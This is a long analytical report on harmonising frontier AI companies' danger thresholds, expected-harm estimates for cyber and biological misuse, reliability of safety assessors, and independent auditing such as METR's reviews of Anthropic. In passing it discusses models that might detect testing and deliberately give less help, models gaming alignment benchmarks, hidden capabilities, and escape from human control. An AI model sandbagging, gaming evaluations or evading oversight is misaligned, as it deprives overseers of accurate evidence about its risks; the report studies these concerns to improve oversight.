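A baseline can also change over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating how serious it is when someone gets round a model's safeguards uses what is already widely available as its baseline. SecurityBrief UK reports Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. A model that found the flaw before it was public would have given attackers a major advantage, but one that found it today would give them none. A changing baseline is sensible for judging the risk of a new leak, but it means ratings from 2026 and 2028 may not be comparable.

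Companies also have to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra once it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that used the same threshold but waited for proof would have treated Astra as below Critical for about three more weeks. A shared threshold would therefore need to specify both the baseline and what companies should do when in doubt.

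### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues propose to translate the different cyber thresholds into one quantity, the expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They make this calculation with and without the AI system, and the difference is the additional harm due to AI. The table shows how this might work for Alder-3, with invented figures for one kind of attack.

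| | Without AI | With Alder-3 on open sale |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 20% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $60 million |

Alder-3 adds $40 million of harm a year in this example. The next step is to multiply that figure by a number that reflects how Alder releases the model. Open sale has a multiplier of 1. If Alder published the weights, criminals could copy the model and remove its safeguards, so the multiplier might be 2, making the added harm $80 million. If Alder sold access only to customers whose identity it had checked, the multiplier might be 0.1, making the added harm $4 million.

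Suppose the industry agreed on a limit of $10 million. Alder could not sell Alder-3 openly, but it could release the model if its safeguards cut exposure to 25 percent (10/40) of the open-sale level. An auditor could then ask for evidence of that reduction.

The method is useful because its answer is an amount of harm, so thresholds like OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's can be put on the same scale. Test results like Alder's 14 successes help estimate the probability of success. The method also shows that a model may be safe enough for vetted customers but too dangerous to publish.

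But the answer depends on easily missed choices, such as the table's assumption that every attacker uses Alder-3. If attackers use it only in the 500 extra attempts, and the original 1,000 still succeed 10 percent of the time, the added harm is 500 × 20% × $200,000, or $20 million, half as much.

Anterola and colleagues make this narrower assumption in their own cyber estimates. They calculate that AI adds $19.2 billion a year to the harm from stolen passwords and accounts. If existing attackers became as successful as the new ones, the same inputs would give $35.2 billion.

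### A usable but uncertain minimum for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues' main calculation assumes open public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They divided cybercrime into ten kinds of attack, from bulk phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure, and estimated the added harm from each. They describe most of the inputs as their own illustrative guesses.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
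|---|---|---|
| Total harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion a year | An outside estimate, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Success rate for complex attacks on large companies | 60% | Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 simulated attacks |
| Success rates for the other kinds of attack | 0.1% to 30% | The authors' guesses |
| How the $500 billion divides among the ten kinds | For example, $80 billion for phishing and account theft | The authors' guesses, chosen to add up to the total |
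| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% more | The authors' guesses |
| Exposure under each form of release | For example, 2 for published weights and 0.001 to 0.09 for vetted customers | The authors' guesses |

With these inputs, open access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Published weights would add $135.8 billion, access with ordinary safety filters $39.3 billion, and access for vetted customers only $0.32 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with the $1 billion in the California and New York laws. To stay below that amount, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what open access allows.

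The conclusion about open access holds even if cybercrime without AI costs only $100 billion a year, but it doesn't help much to separate dangerous models from safer ones. Anterola and colleagues also give a total of $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, which is still about fifty times the reference amount. The total remains high because 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from common, fairly unskilled crimes such as phishing, which are estimated without using the simulated attack.

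The total assumes that 60 percent of complex attacks succeed. The authors also estimate this rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, which gives 8.4 percent, and they do not resolve the difference. Using the lower rate would reduce the total to about $52 billion. The total also leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders. If that help cancelled three-quarters of the extra harm from the less skilled crimes, the total would be $30.7 billion. The $1 billion figure in California's law applies to a single incident, while the total covers a year of mostly small crimes.

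Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed minimum on the attack itself rather than the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the whole 32-step attack at all. Every company would use the same test set-up and a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit matters because models get further with more tokens. No model had completed the attack before 2026, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both had by April, so both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

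This rule is clear and outsiders can check it, unlike the companies' own wording. But the leading companies had already passed this threshold when the proposal appeared, so it would mainly affect companies that are catching up. For stronger models, Anterola and colleagues suggest higher thresholds, including the ability to find unknown flaws without help and to break into well-protected systems from start to finish.

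Another weakness of the rule is that a single lucky run can trigger it, which Anterola and colleagues meant to prevent. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, any success meets that requirement. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent.

The number of runs therefore matters a great deal. A model that completes the attack in 2 percent of runs has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 runs, and an 87 percent chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues say that companies should fix the number in advance. All companies would also have to use the same number, or one could make its model look safer by testing it less.

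### Too little evidence for biological weapons

For biological weapons, the companies' wording is closer. All three have a lower threshold for models that give significant help to people with limited skills or resources. But Anthropic wrote in April that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed even this threshold. It also wrote that many models would pass a literal reading of its higher threshold, for novel weapons, but that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind.

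The company rewrote the higher threshold in May (Anthropic, 2026, list of changes). A model now reaches the threshold if it can stand in for one of the few leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. This definition is clearer but still hard to test.

The expected-harm method doesn't solve the problem. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the usual harm. Experts can estimate them, but they can't check their estimates against outcomes the way they can check phishing estimates against crime data.

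The available tests also tend to measure the wrong part of the task. Suppose a project has three stages, with chances of success of 50, 10 and 2 percent, so the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.1 percent. An AI system that made the first stage certain would only double that chance, while one that raised the last stage from 2 to 20 percent would multiply it by ten. Written tests mostly cover knowledge and planning, where leading models already score near the maximum on some tests, and provide much less information about the practical stages that stop most people.

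That comparison assumes each stage can be completed in only one way. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent. Anterola and colleagues warn that simply multiplying the stages' probabilities can therefore understate the risk. They also think automated laboratories are gradually weakening the practical barriers.

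The most relevant tests are trials that cover most of the process and compare people with and without the model. According to Anterola and colleagues, only Anthropic runs them, and outsiders can't repeat them. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the warning threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance. A model might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

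With such evidence, companies rely on caution or judgement. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence that it was. Anterola and colleagues describe what a minimum would require but do not propose one that companies could use today. It would need experts' estimates for each stage, especially the difficult ones, and a preset increase in the overall chance of success that would trigger action. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the missing estimates in connection with the EU's AI Act.

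### A speed limit for automated AI research

The third kind of threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Expected harm is no use here because nobody can yet trace the paths by which faster research would cause damage. But the three companies all refer to the speed of progress, so Anterola and colleagues look for a rate that fits all three texts:

- **OpenAI** refers to a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.
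- **Anthropic** refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two ordinary years.
- **Google DeepMind** refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress, although they look very different. Anthropic's threshold is twice the ordinary rate of progress for 12 months, which produces 24 months of ordinary progress, or 12 extra. OpenAI's is five times the ordinary rate for "several months". If that means three months, it produces 15 months of ordinary progress, which is also 12 extra. The two match only if both companies also measure from the same ordinary rate. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit either threshold.

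The proposed minimum is progress at five times the ordinary rate for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues would measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one. They tried it on Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when it came out 134 days earlier. That gain is equivalent to about 43.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times Anthropic's ordinary rate of 16.4 and well below the fivefold minimum.

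If Anthropic kept up this speed for a year, it would make about 32 months of ordinary progress in 12, far more than a doubling, yet it would never reach the common minimum. The two companies' thresholds are equal only for a short, very fast burst. For slower acceleration that lasts longer, the common minimum is much weaker than Anthropic's own threshold. Companies may set stricter limits for themselves, but a shared rule that misses this kind of acceleration would give those that don't little reason to prepare for it.

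The index also can't show why progress sped up. Anthropic's threshold applies only if automated research is a plausible cause, whereas the index would rise just as fast if a company had bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues reply that very fast progress warrants caution whatever the cause, because other risks would grow faster too. They also note that a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower, so auditors might need to see models before release.

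Anthropic has also changed the wording of its threshold. Version 3.4 requires progress to be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed much to research. Further acceleration must also seem likely, whereas in version 3.2 it only had to be possible. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach, so its match with OpenAI's would have to be recalculated.

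This proposal is the closest of the three to a working harmonised threshold because it has a number, a way to measure it and some basis in what the companies have already accepted. The cyber proposal has a usable test but no reliable way to link the test results to the amount of harm.

### When the same words hide different tests

Several vocabularies for AI already exist. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard, was published in 2022, before the first company framework. It defines general terms such as "AI system" and "training data", but its definitions won't help an assessor decide whether Alder-3 is dangerous.

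The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is more specific. The Forum, the industry's existing joint body, wrote it because companies' evaluations differed substantially in methods, purpose and terminology. It distinguishes three aims:

- A **maximal capability evaluation** measures what a model can do before the company adds safeguards. Alder's 50 simulated attacks are an example.
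- A **safeguard evaluation** measures what users can still get out of the model once the safeguards are in place. Alder's outside testers did this when they tried 1,000 times to beat its filter.
- An **uplift study** compares how well people do a task with the model and without it.

These labels would clear up only part of the confusion in comparing Alder's results with Birch's. Birch could not call its test a maximal capability evaluation if its model still refused harmful requests, but both companies could use that label correctly and still run very different tests.

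This happens even with tests that share a name. The best published success rate that Anterola and colleagues found on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks was about 20 percent. OpenAI reported 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5, but on a subset of the tasks and with its own test software. Some of the difference is surely because GPT-5.5 is a better model, but readers can't tell how much. Similarly, Anthropic calculated its Epoch index scores from a different selection of tests, and warned that they were not directly comparable with the public ones.

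Shared terms for safeguards can be just as loose. RAND, a research organisation, published a scale of security levels for protecting model weights, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to it. For models that could automate AI research, both companies recommend roughly level 4 for the whole industry. But Google DeepMind says it follows the goals of RAND's levels and not the specific measures listed with them, so two companies could both claim level 4 while using different security measures.

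To make their results comparable, Alder and Birch would have to agree on every detail of the test, including the token limit and the number of runs. The simplest way to ensure this would be for one outside body to run the same secret test on both models, as Hassabis proposes.

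## Whether a shared pool of assessors gives reliable judgements

If one outside body ran the same secret test on every model, readers could compare how often Alder-3 and Birch's model break into a network. But tests can't answer some of the questions in a safety assessment, such as whether Alder's security is good enough for the model it has built. To judge that, someone has to read Alder's records and interview its staff. If two trained teams would reach different verdicts on the same records, Alder's result depends partly on which team it gets.

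### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Interrater agreement is how far independent assessors give the same rating on the same evidence. Counting how often they agree can be a very misleading way to measure it, because they may often agree by chance. Suppose two assessors check the same 100 of Alder's safeguards, and each passes 90 and fails 10. If both chose their ten failures at random, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So an agreement rate of 82 percent would be no evidence that their judgements are reliable.

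Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is also common in studies of medical diagnosis:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the assessors always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. If Alder's two assessors agreed on 92 safeguards, kappa would be (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56.

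El Emam and Goldenson work through a hypothetical example with the four ratings used in SPICE, from fully achieved to not achieved. They give proportions, which match the following counts for 39 ratings.

| | Group B: fully | Group B: largely | Group B: partially | Group B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: fully | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Group A: largely | 0 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| Group A: partially | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
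| Group A: not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 11 | 18 | 8 | 39 |

The groups agree on the 15 ratings along the diagonal, a proportion of 0.384. Multiplying the two groups' rates of using each rating and adding the results gives the agreement expected by chance. Group A chose "fully" at a rate of 0.256 and Group B at 0.051, so by chance both would choose it at a rate of about 0.013. The same step gives 0.108 for "largely", 0.142 for "partially" and 0.010 for "not", and the four figures total 0.273.

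Kappa is therefore (0.384 − 0.273) / (1 − 0.273), or 0.153, which is only slightly better than chance.

Group A gave the higher rating in 23 of the 24 disagreements in the table, so it is more lenient, and training the two groups together might fix much of the problem. The ratings were only one step apart in 20 of the 24, but ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. A weighted kappa, which takes into account the number of steps, is 0.33 for the same table.

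A one-step difference can still matter a great deal, because a process needs a rating of at least "largely achieved" to reach a level. In 14 of the 39 ratings, only one group's verdict would meet that standard.

### What the SPICE trials found

The SPICE project measured agreement between assessors during real assessments. The organisers split each assessment team into two or more groups, whose members all met the minimum requirements for training and experience. The groups attended the same interviews and read the same documents, then rated each process independently of one another. Afterwards they met, settled their differences and gave the organisation a single result, as in a normal assessment.

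In *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, El Emam combined four of these studies. They covered 19 projects at seven European organisations and produced 70 usable values of kappa, each for one process on one project. Every "group" was a single assessor. The last column of the table converts kappa into raw agreement, assuming chance agreement of 30 percent.

| Point in the distribution | Kappa | Ratings on which assessors would agree |
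|---|---|---|
| A quarter of cases were at or below | 0.44 | 61% |
| Half were at or below | 0.62 | 73% |
| Three-quarters were at or below | 0.78 | 85% |

These results are fairly good by the standards of medicine. A common benchmark for doctors' diagnoses treats kappa below 0.40 as poor and above 0.75 as excellent, and the typical software assessment falls between the two. El Emam also expects teams of two or three assessors to agree with other teams more than single assessors agree with each other, which would mean the figures understate agreement between full teams.

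But El Emam excluded one case because an assessor was extremely biased, and a company being assessed can't exclude an assessor like that. His benchmark also only ranks assessments against each other. A kappa above 0.78 counts as "excellent" because only a quarter of the trials did better. He did not try to work out how much agreement a buyer would need before relying on a rating to award a contract.

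How much agreement assessors need depends on how the framework combines their ratings. Suppose a company deserves to pass all six process areas at CMM level 2, but a team has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly failing it on each one. The company then has a 26 percent chance of missing the level (1 − 0.95⁶). If two teams assess it independently with this error rate, there is a 39 percent chance that one will award the level and the other won't. Alder's rule that every safeguard must pass before release would magnify small disagreements in the same way.

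### Bias, experience and the timing of ratings

In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* (1996), El Emam, Briand and Smith examined 15 processes that two assessors had rated separately. Agreement on six fell below the minimum the researchers had set. In three of those six, the cause was systematic bias by an assessor from inside or outside the organisation.

Insiders may favour their own organisation, or they may know things that outsiders don't. Outsiders may give low ratings to practices they don't understand. El Emam and Goldenson write in their summary of the evidence that teams with both kinds of assessor seem less prone to bias, but in their more detailed discussion they report that some mixed teams were biased too. Both may be true, because members of a mixed team can still be biased but have a chance to notice it when they compare ratings.

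At a SPICE meeting in 1996, researchers asked assessors which factors strongly influenced the reliability of assessments. Of the 26 who responded, 24 chose the lead assessor's experience and competence, and 22 chose the clarity of the process definitions. Only three chose whether the assessors were internal or external, although that accounted for half of the failures in the study of 15 processes.

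The evidence on experience is consistent with the survey, but it is limited. El Emam and Goldenson cite only one study, from a training course, in which inexperienced assessors gave quite different ratings from experienced ones. Another study found that assessors agreed more about weak processes if they waited to rate them until they had seen all the evidence. Teams whose initial ratings are more similar also spend less time reaching a consensus, which makes the assessment cheaper.

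El Emam, Goldenson and Briand studied two early assessments and found at least moderate agreement between the teams, which became almost perfect when the researchers gave less weight to small disagreements. El Emam later warned, however, that nobody had devised a satisfactory set of weights for process assessments.

This is moderately encouraging for a shared AI framework, which could provide clear definitions and experienced assessors. But assessors in the trials tended to agree more about mature processes than immature ones, probably because mature processes leave better evidence. Most AI companies' safety processes are only a few years old, so assessors may agree less about them.

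### The same evidence, but not the same assessment

The SPICE trials also made agreement easier by giving both groups the same evidence. Suppose one team at Alder asks for the log of every time an employee switched off the public filter, and finds that it happened often. A second team working alone might never think to ask for the log, but in the trials it would have seen it anyway.

The researchers had good reasons not to have two groups interview each engineer separately. The engineer might learn from the first interview what to say in the second, and repeating every interview would have been expensive. But as El Emam and Goldenson acknowledge, this means the studies measured the reliability of ratings, not of whole assessments.

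The difference is probably larger in AI, where assessors often have to create their own evidence. A skilled team may get Alder-3 to take over a network that a less skilled team thinks Alder-3 can't take over. The two teams might agree completely about what each result means and still report different levels of danger.

### How software assessors became a profession

Software assessment had trained assessors because the owners of models such as CMMI controlled who could give official grades. To become a CMMI lead appraiser, candidates took a course on the model and served on appraisal teams. They then trained as leaders and ran an appraisal while an experienced appraiser observed. Lead appraisers had to submit their results for a quality check and could lose their authorisation.

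Automotive SPICE has a similar set of grades for assessors, run by a certification scheme called intacs. Provisional assessors have passed a course and an exam, but normally work under someone more senior. They need experience of real assessments to become competent assessors, who can lead a team. Principal assessors have even more experience.

A pool of certified assessors takes time to build. CMMI had about 500 certified lead appraisers by 2013, two decades after the standard version of the CMM appeared. Certification also doesn't guarantee that assessors will agree. The assessors in the SPICE trials were professionals who met the project's requirements, but kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.44 or less in a quarter of cases.

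*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with several levels of certificate and extra endorsements for specialists. A cyber specialist, for example, might not be qualified to judge a test on biological weapons. The paper also recommends that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The three leading AI companies are planning an industry body that would qualify auditors. This would cover the first proposal, but the body might find it hard to discipline an auditor for being too lenient with one of its members.

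### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Competent assessors may still give a false report if the company that pays them wants one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy for this in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports.

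Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four features:

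1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

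Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) The dirtiest plants improved most, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and was now getting more truthful reports.

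This is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. It is also a reason not to rely on certification, since Gujarat's auditors were already certified. The White House accord has a similar weakness, because it leaves each AI company to hire its own auditor by 31 December.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment doesn't show that a pooled fund would be enough by itself. They expect the changes to depend on each other. Without random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and without checks, they could keep the higher fee and skip the measurements. Separate, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments also helped.

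### Checking AI auditors in the same way

A pooled fund for AI could copy most of this. Suppose an assessor wants to please Alder and reports that Alder-3 took over the test network in only 4 of 50 runs, which is below Alder's limit of 5. A second team repeats the test and counts 14 takeovers. If the model's true success rate is 28 percent, an honest assessor would see 4 or fewer takeovers in less than 1 in 1,000 such tests, so the fund would have good reason to investigate the first assessor.

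Judgements are harder to check. Suppose the first assessor rates Alder's security as largely adequate and the second rates it as partially adequate. In the SPICE trials, experienced people with no obvious reason to lie often disagreed by that much. If the fund cut the first assessor's pay, it might punish an honest opinion, and other assessors would learn to guess what the second team would say. The fund would need to know how often honest assessors disagree before it could treat disagreement as a sign of bias.

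Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of assessors to choose from. If each of 12 companies had two full assessments a year, and the fund repeated a fifth of them, there would be about 29 assessments a year. Eight teams could manage that if each did four. Eight teams isn't many compared with 500 lead appraisers, but each team would need people who understood cyberattacks, biology and the training of AI models, and who had no ties to the company being assessed.

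Assigning auditors at random also wouldn't give them more information. Gujarat's auditors could put an instrument in a chimney, but an AI auditor usually sees only what the company agrees to provide.

### The few organisations that assess AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) said that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few experts knew both a risk area and how to draw out a model's abilities. Assessors also designed their studies differently, which made their results hard to compare.

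The supply of assessors has since grown a little. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments has four organisations, including METR. A systematic mistake by METR could therefore affect the assessments of both companies. But sharing an assessor also makes companies easier to compare. METR had already tried this in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

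Assessors also do different jobs. The Forum's report describes three:

- **Confirmation** checks the company's own work. An assessor might repeat Alder's 50 attacks, or read its report and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion.
- **Robustness** assessments use methods that the assessor chooses. An assessor might attack Alder's filter in ways that Alder's testers had not considered.
- **Supplementation** adds skills or staff that the company lacks. A biologist might help Alder design a test, for example.

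If an assessor helps Alder design a test and later confirms that the test is sound, the assessor is judging its own work. A shared pool would have to assign these jobs to different assessors. The Forum's report also describes companies choosing when and how deeply to involve assessors, based on what they think will be most informative. This is sensible for a company that wants to learn, but an auditor who answers to the public also needs to examine areas the company would prefer it didn't.

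### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose to label each audit with an AI Assurance Level, which says how much confidence it can provide.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | More reliance on information from the company, and a narrower focus on particular systems | The best current practice, and their recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and attention to risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
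| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a wider view of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The labels would help readers interpret a favourable report. "We found no serious problems" means much less from an auditor who only read Alder's summary than from one who inspected its training runs. But the levels describe how deep an audit goes, so two auditors could each audit Alder at AAL-2 and still disagree about whether it was safe.

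Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. If Alder modifies its filter, old reports on it should no longer count. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. People who move between companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. They want urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that changing who pays should come first.

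Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles well, but their organisations might gain from a larger market for audits.

### What access METR gets at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how quickly access can change. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also run its own tests on the model for ten business days. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

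In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members got company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information from its publications.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still falls short of real independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants might disqualify METR. He adds that METR has too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take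 away.

The point about authority is hard to dispute, since Anthropic granted the access voluntarily. The point about independence matters too, but judging by METR's published findings, its ties to Anthropic don't seem to have stopped it from criticising the company.

### What METR found

Anthropic regularly publishes reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several sections of them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

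The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public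 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a framework recorded only the final rating, Anthropic and METR would both enter "low" and seem to agree, but their reasons have different consequences. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, it may stay low when Anthropic builds a more capable model, but if it is low because the current model has limited abilities, it could rise with the next one. Assessors using a shared framework should therefore rate each step of the argument as well as the conclusion.

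The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. However, Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

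The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of deeper access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A second team with the same access might well have interpreted it differently.

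### A trial for AI assessors

None of this work provides a kappa for AI safety assessors. The Forum's report says that assessors' methods differ, but it doesn't measure how often their verdicts differ. Each of METR's reviews gives one organisation's view. SaferAI's scores for company frameworks might have been used to measure agreement, but its reviewers checked existing scores instead of giving their own, so there was no second independent set to compare.

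A body like the planned Standards Authority could copy the SPICE method at modest cost. It could take the complete records for a model already on sale, remove the most sensitive details, and give the same file to several trained teams. Each team would rate every step of the company's safety argument before talking to the others.

The trial would need plenty of ratings. With only 39, as in El Emam and Goldenson's example, the margin of error for kappa is about ±0.2, so a result of 0.153 could easily be due to chance. With 400, the margin would be about ±0.07, assuming in both cases that the ratings are independent. In a second stage, the teams could gather their own evidence, which the SPICE trials never tested. If they agreed in the first stage but not in the second, the body would know it needed to standardise how assessors investigate as well as how they rate.

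Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. Companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. On this view, agreement between teams would probably be low in a trial held today. It could also be high for a bad reason, if all the teams trusted the same alignment benchmark and the model had learned to game it.

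## Whether good assessment results predict good products

Even if every team of assessors gave Alder the same rating, the rating could still be a poor guide to how safe Alder-3 is. El Emam and Goldenson give the example of a car's fuel gauge that always reads five litres too high. The readings are consistent, but a driver who trusts them will run out of fuel.

An assessment has predictive validity if organisations with better results also produce better work. In software, researchers have mostly found this, but they have had much more trouble showing that a better process caused the better work.

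### A warning from Nolan's stages

Richard Nolan based his 1973 theory of how companies learn to use computers on the budgets of three firms. The theory had four stages: initiation, contagion, control and integration. In the last stage, a firm plans its computing well and its staff know how to use it. Nolan and his colleagues later expanded the theory to six stages and turned the description into advice for managers.

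Textbooks taught this stage hypothesis, but later studies mostly didn't support it. If firms develop in stages, their signs of maturity should improve together. A review that El Emam and Goldenson cite found that the signs did not reliably move together, or even always in the same direction. Some scholars still thought the theory was useful for organising research.

The CMM is also a theory of stages, and it too spread before anyone had tested it properly. Jones, who ran a rival model, complained that the CMM's makers had deployed it "without any kind of serious evaluation or testing of the concept". El Emam and Goldenson accept this criticism of the early years, but add that researchers can't study a model's effects in real companies until some companies have adopted it.

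An AI consortium would have the same problem, so it should collect data on product outcomes from the start. It should also check whether its grades measure a single quality. If companies with good security were no better than others at testing their models, a single maturity level for both would be misleading.

### What the software studies found

By 1999, there were enough studies that El Emam and Goldenson called complaints about a lack of evidence outdated. Both had worked on the models they were reviewing, and the CMM's owner employed Goldenson. The table shows some of the studies in their review.

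| What researchers studied | What they found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force contracts at different CMM levels | Projects at higher levels were generally closer to their planned cost and schedule | One customer |
| 15 projects in one organisation | All the results pointed in the expected direction, but the evidence was not strong | Few projects |
| Defects in one organisation's finished software | Better processes went with fewer defects, after adjusting for software size and staff ability | One organisation |
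| Effort needed for software projects | Projects that met more of the CMM's goals took less effort, after adjusting for size and experience | The gains shrank as processes improved |
| Clients of Jones's company, on its own seven-level scale | From the lowest level to the highest, productivity rose 350%, defects fell 90% and schedules shortened 70% | Staff reconstructed missing figures from memory |
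| Projects assessed with SPICE | In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, better software design went with better results on five of six measures; evidence for smaller ones was weak | Performance figures came from questionnaires |

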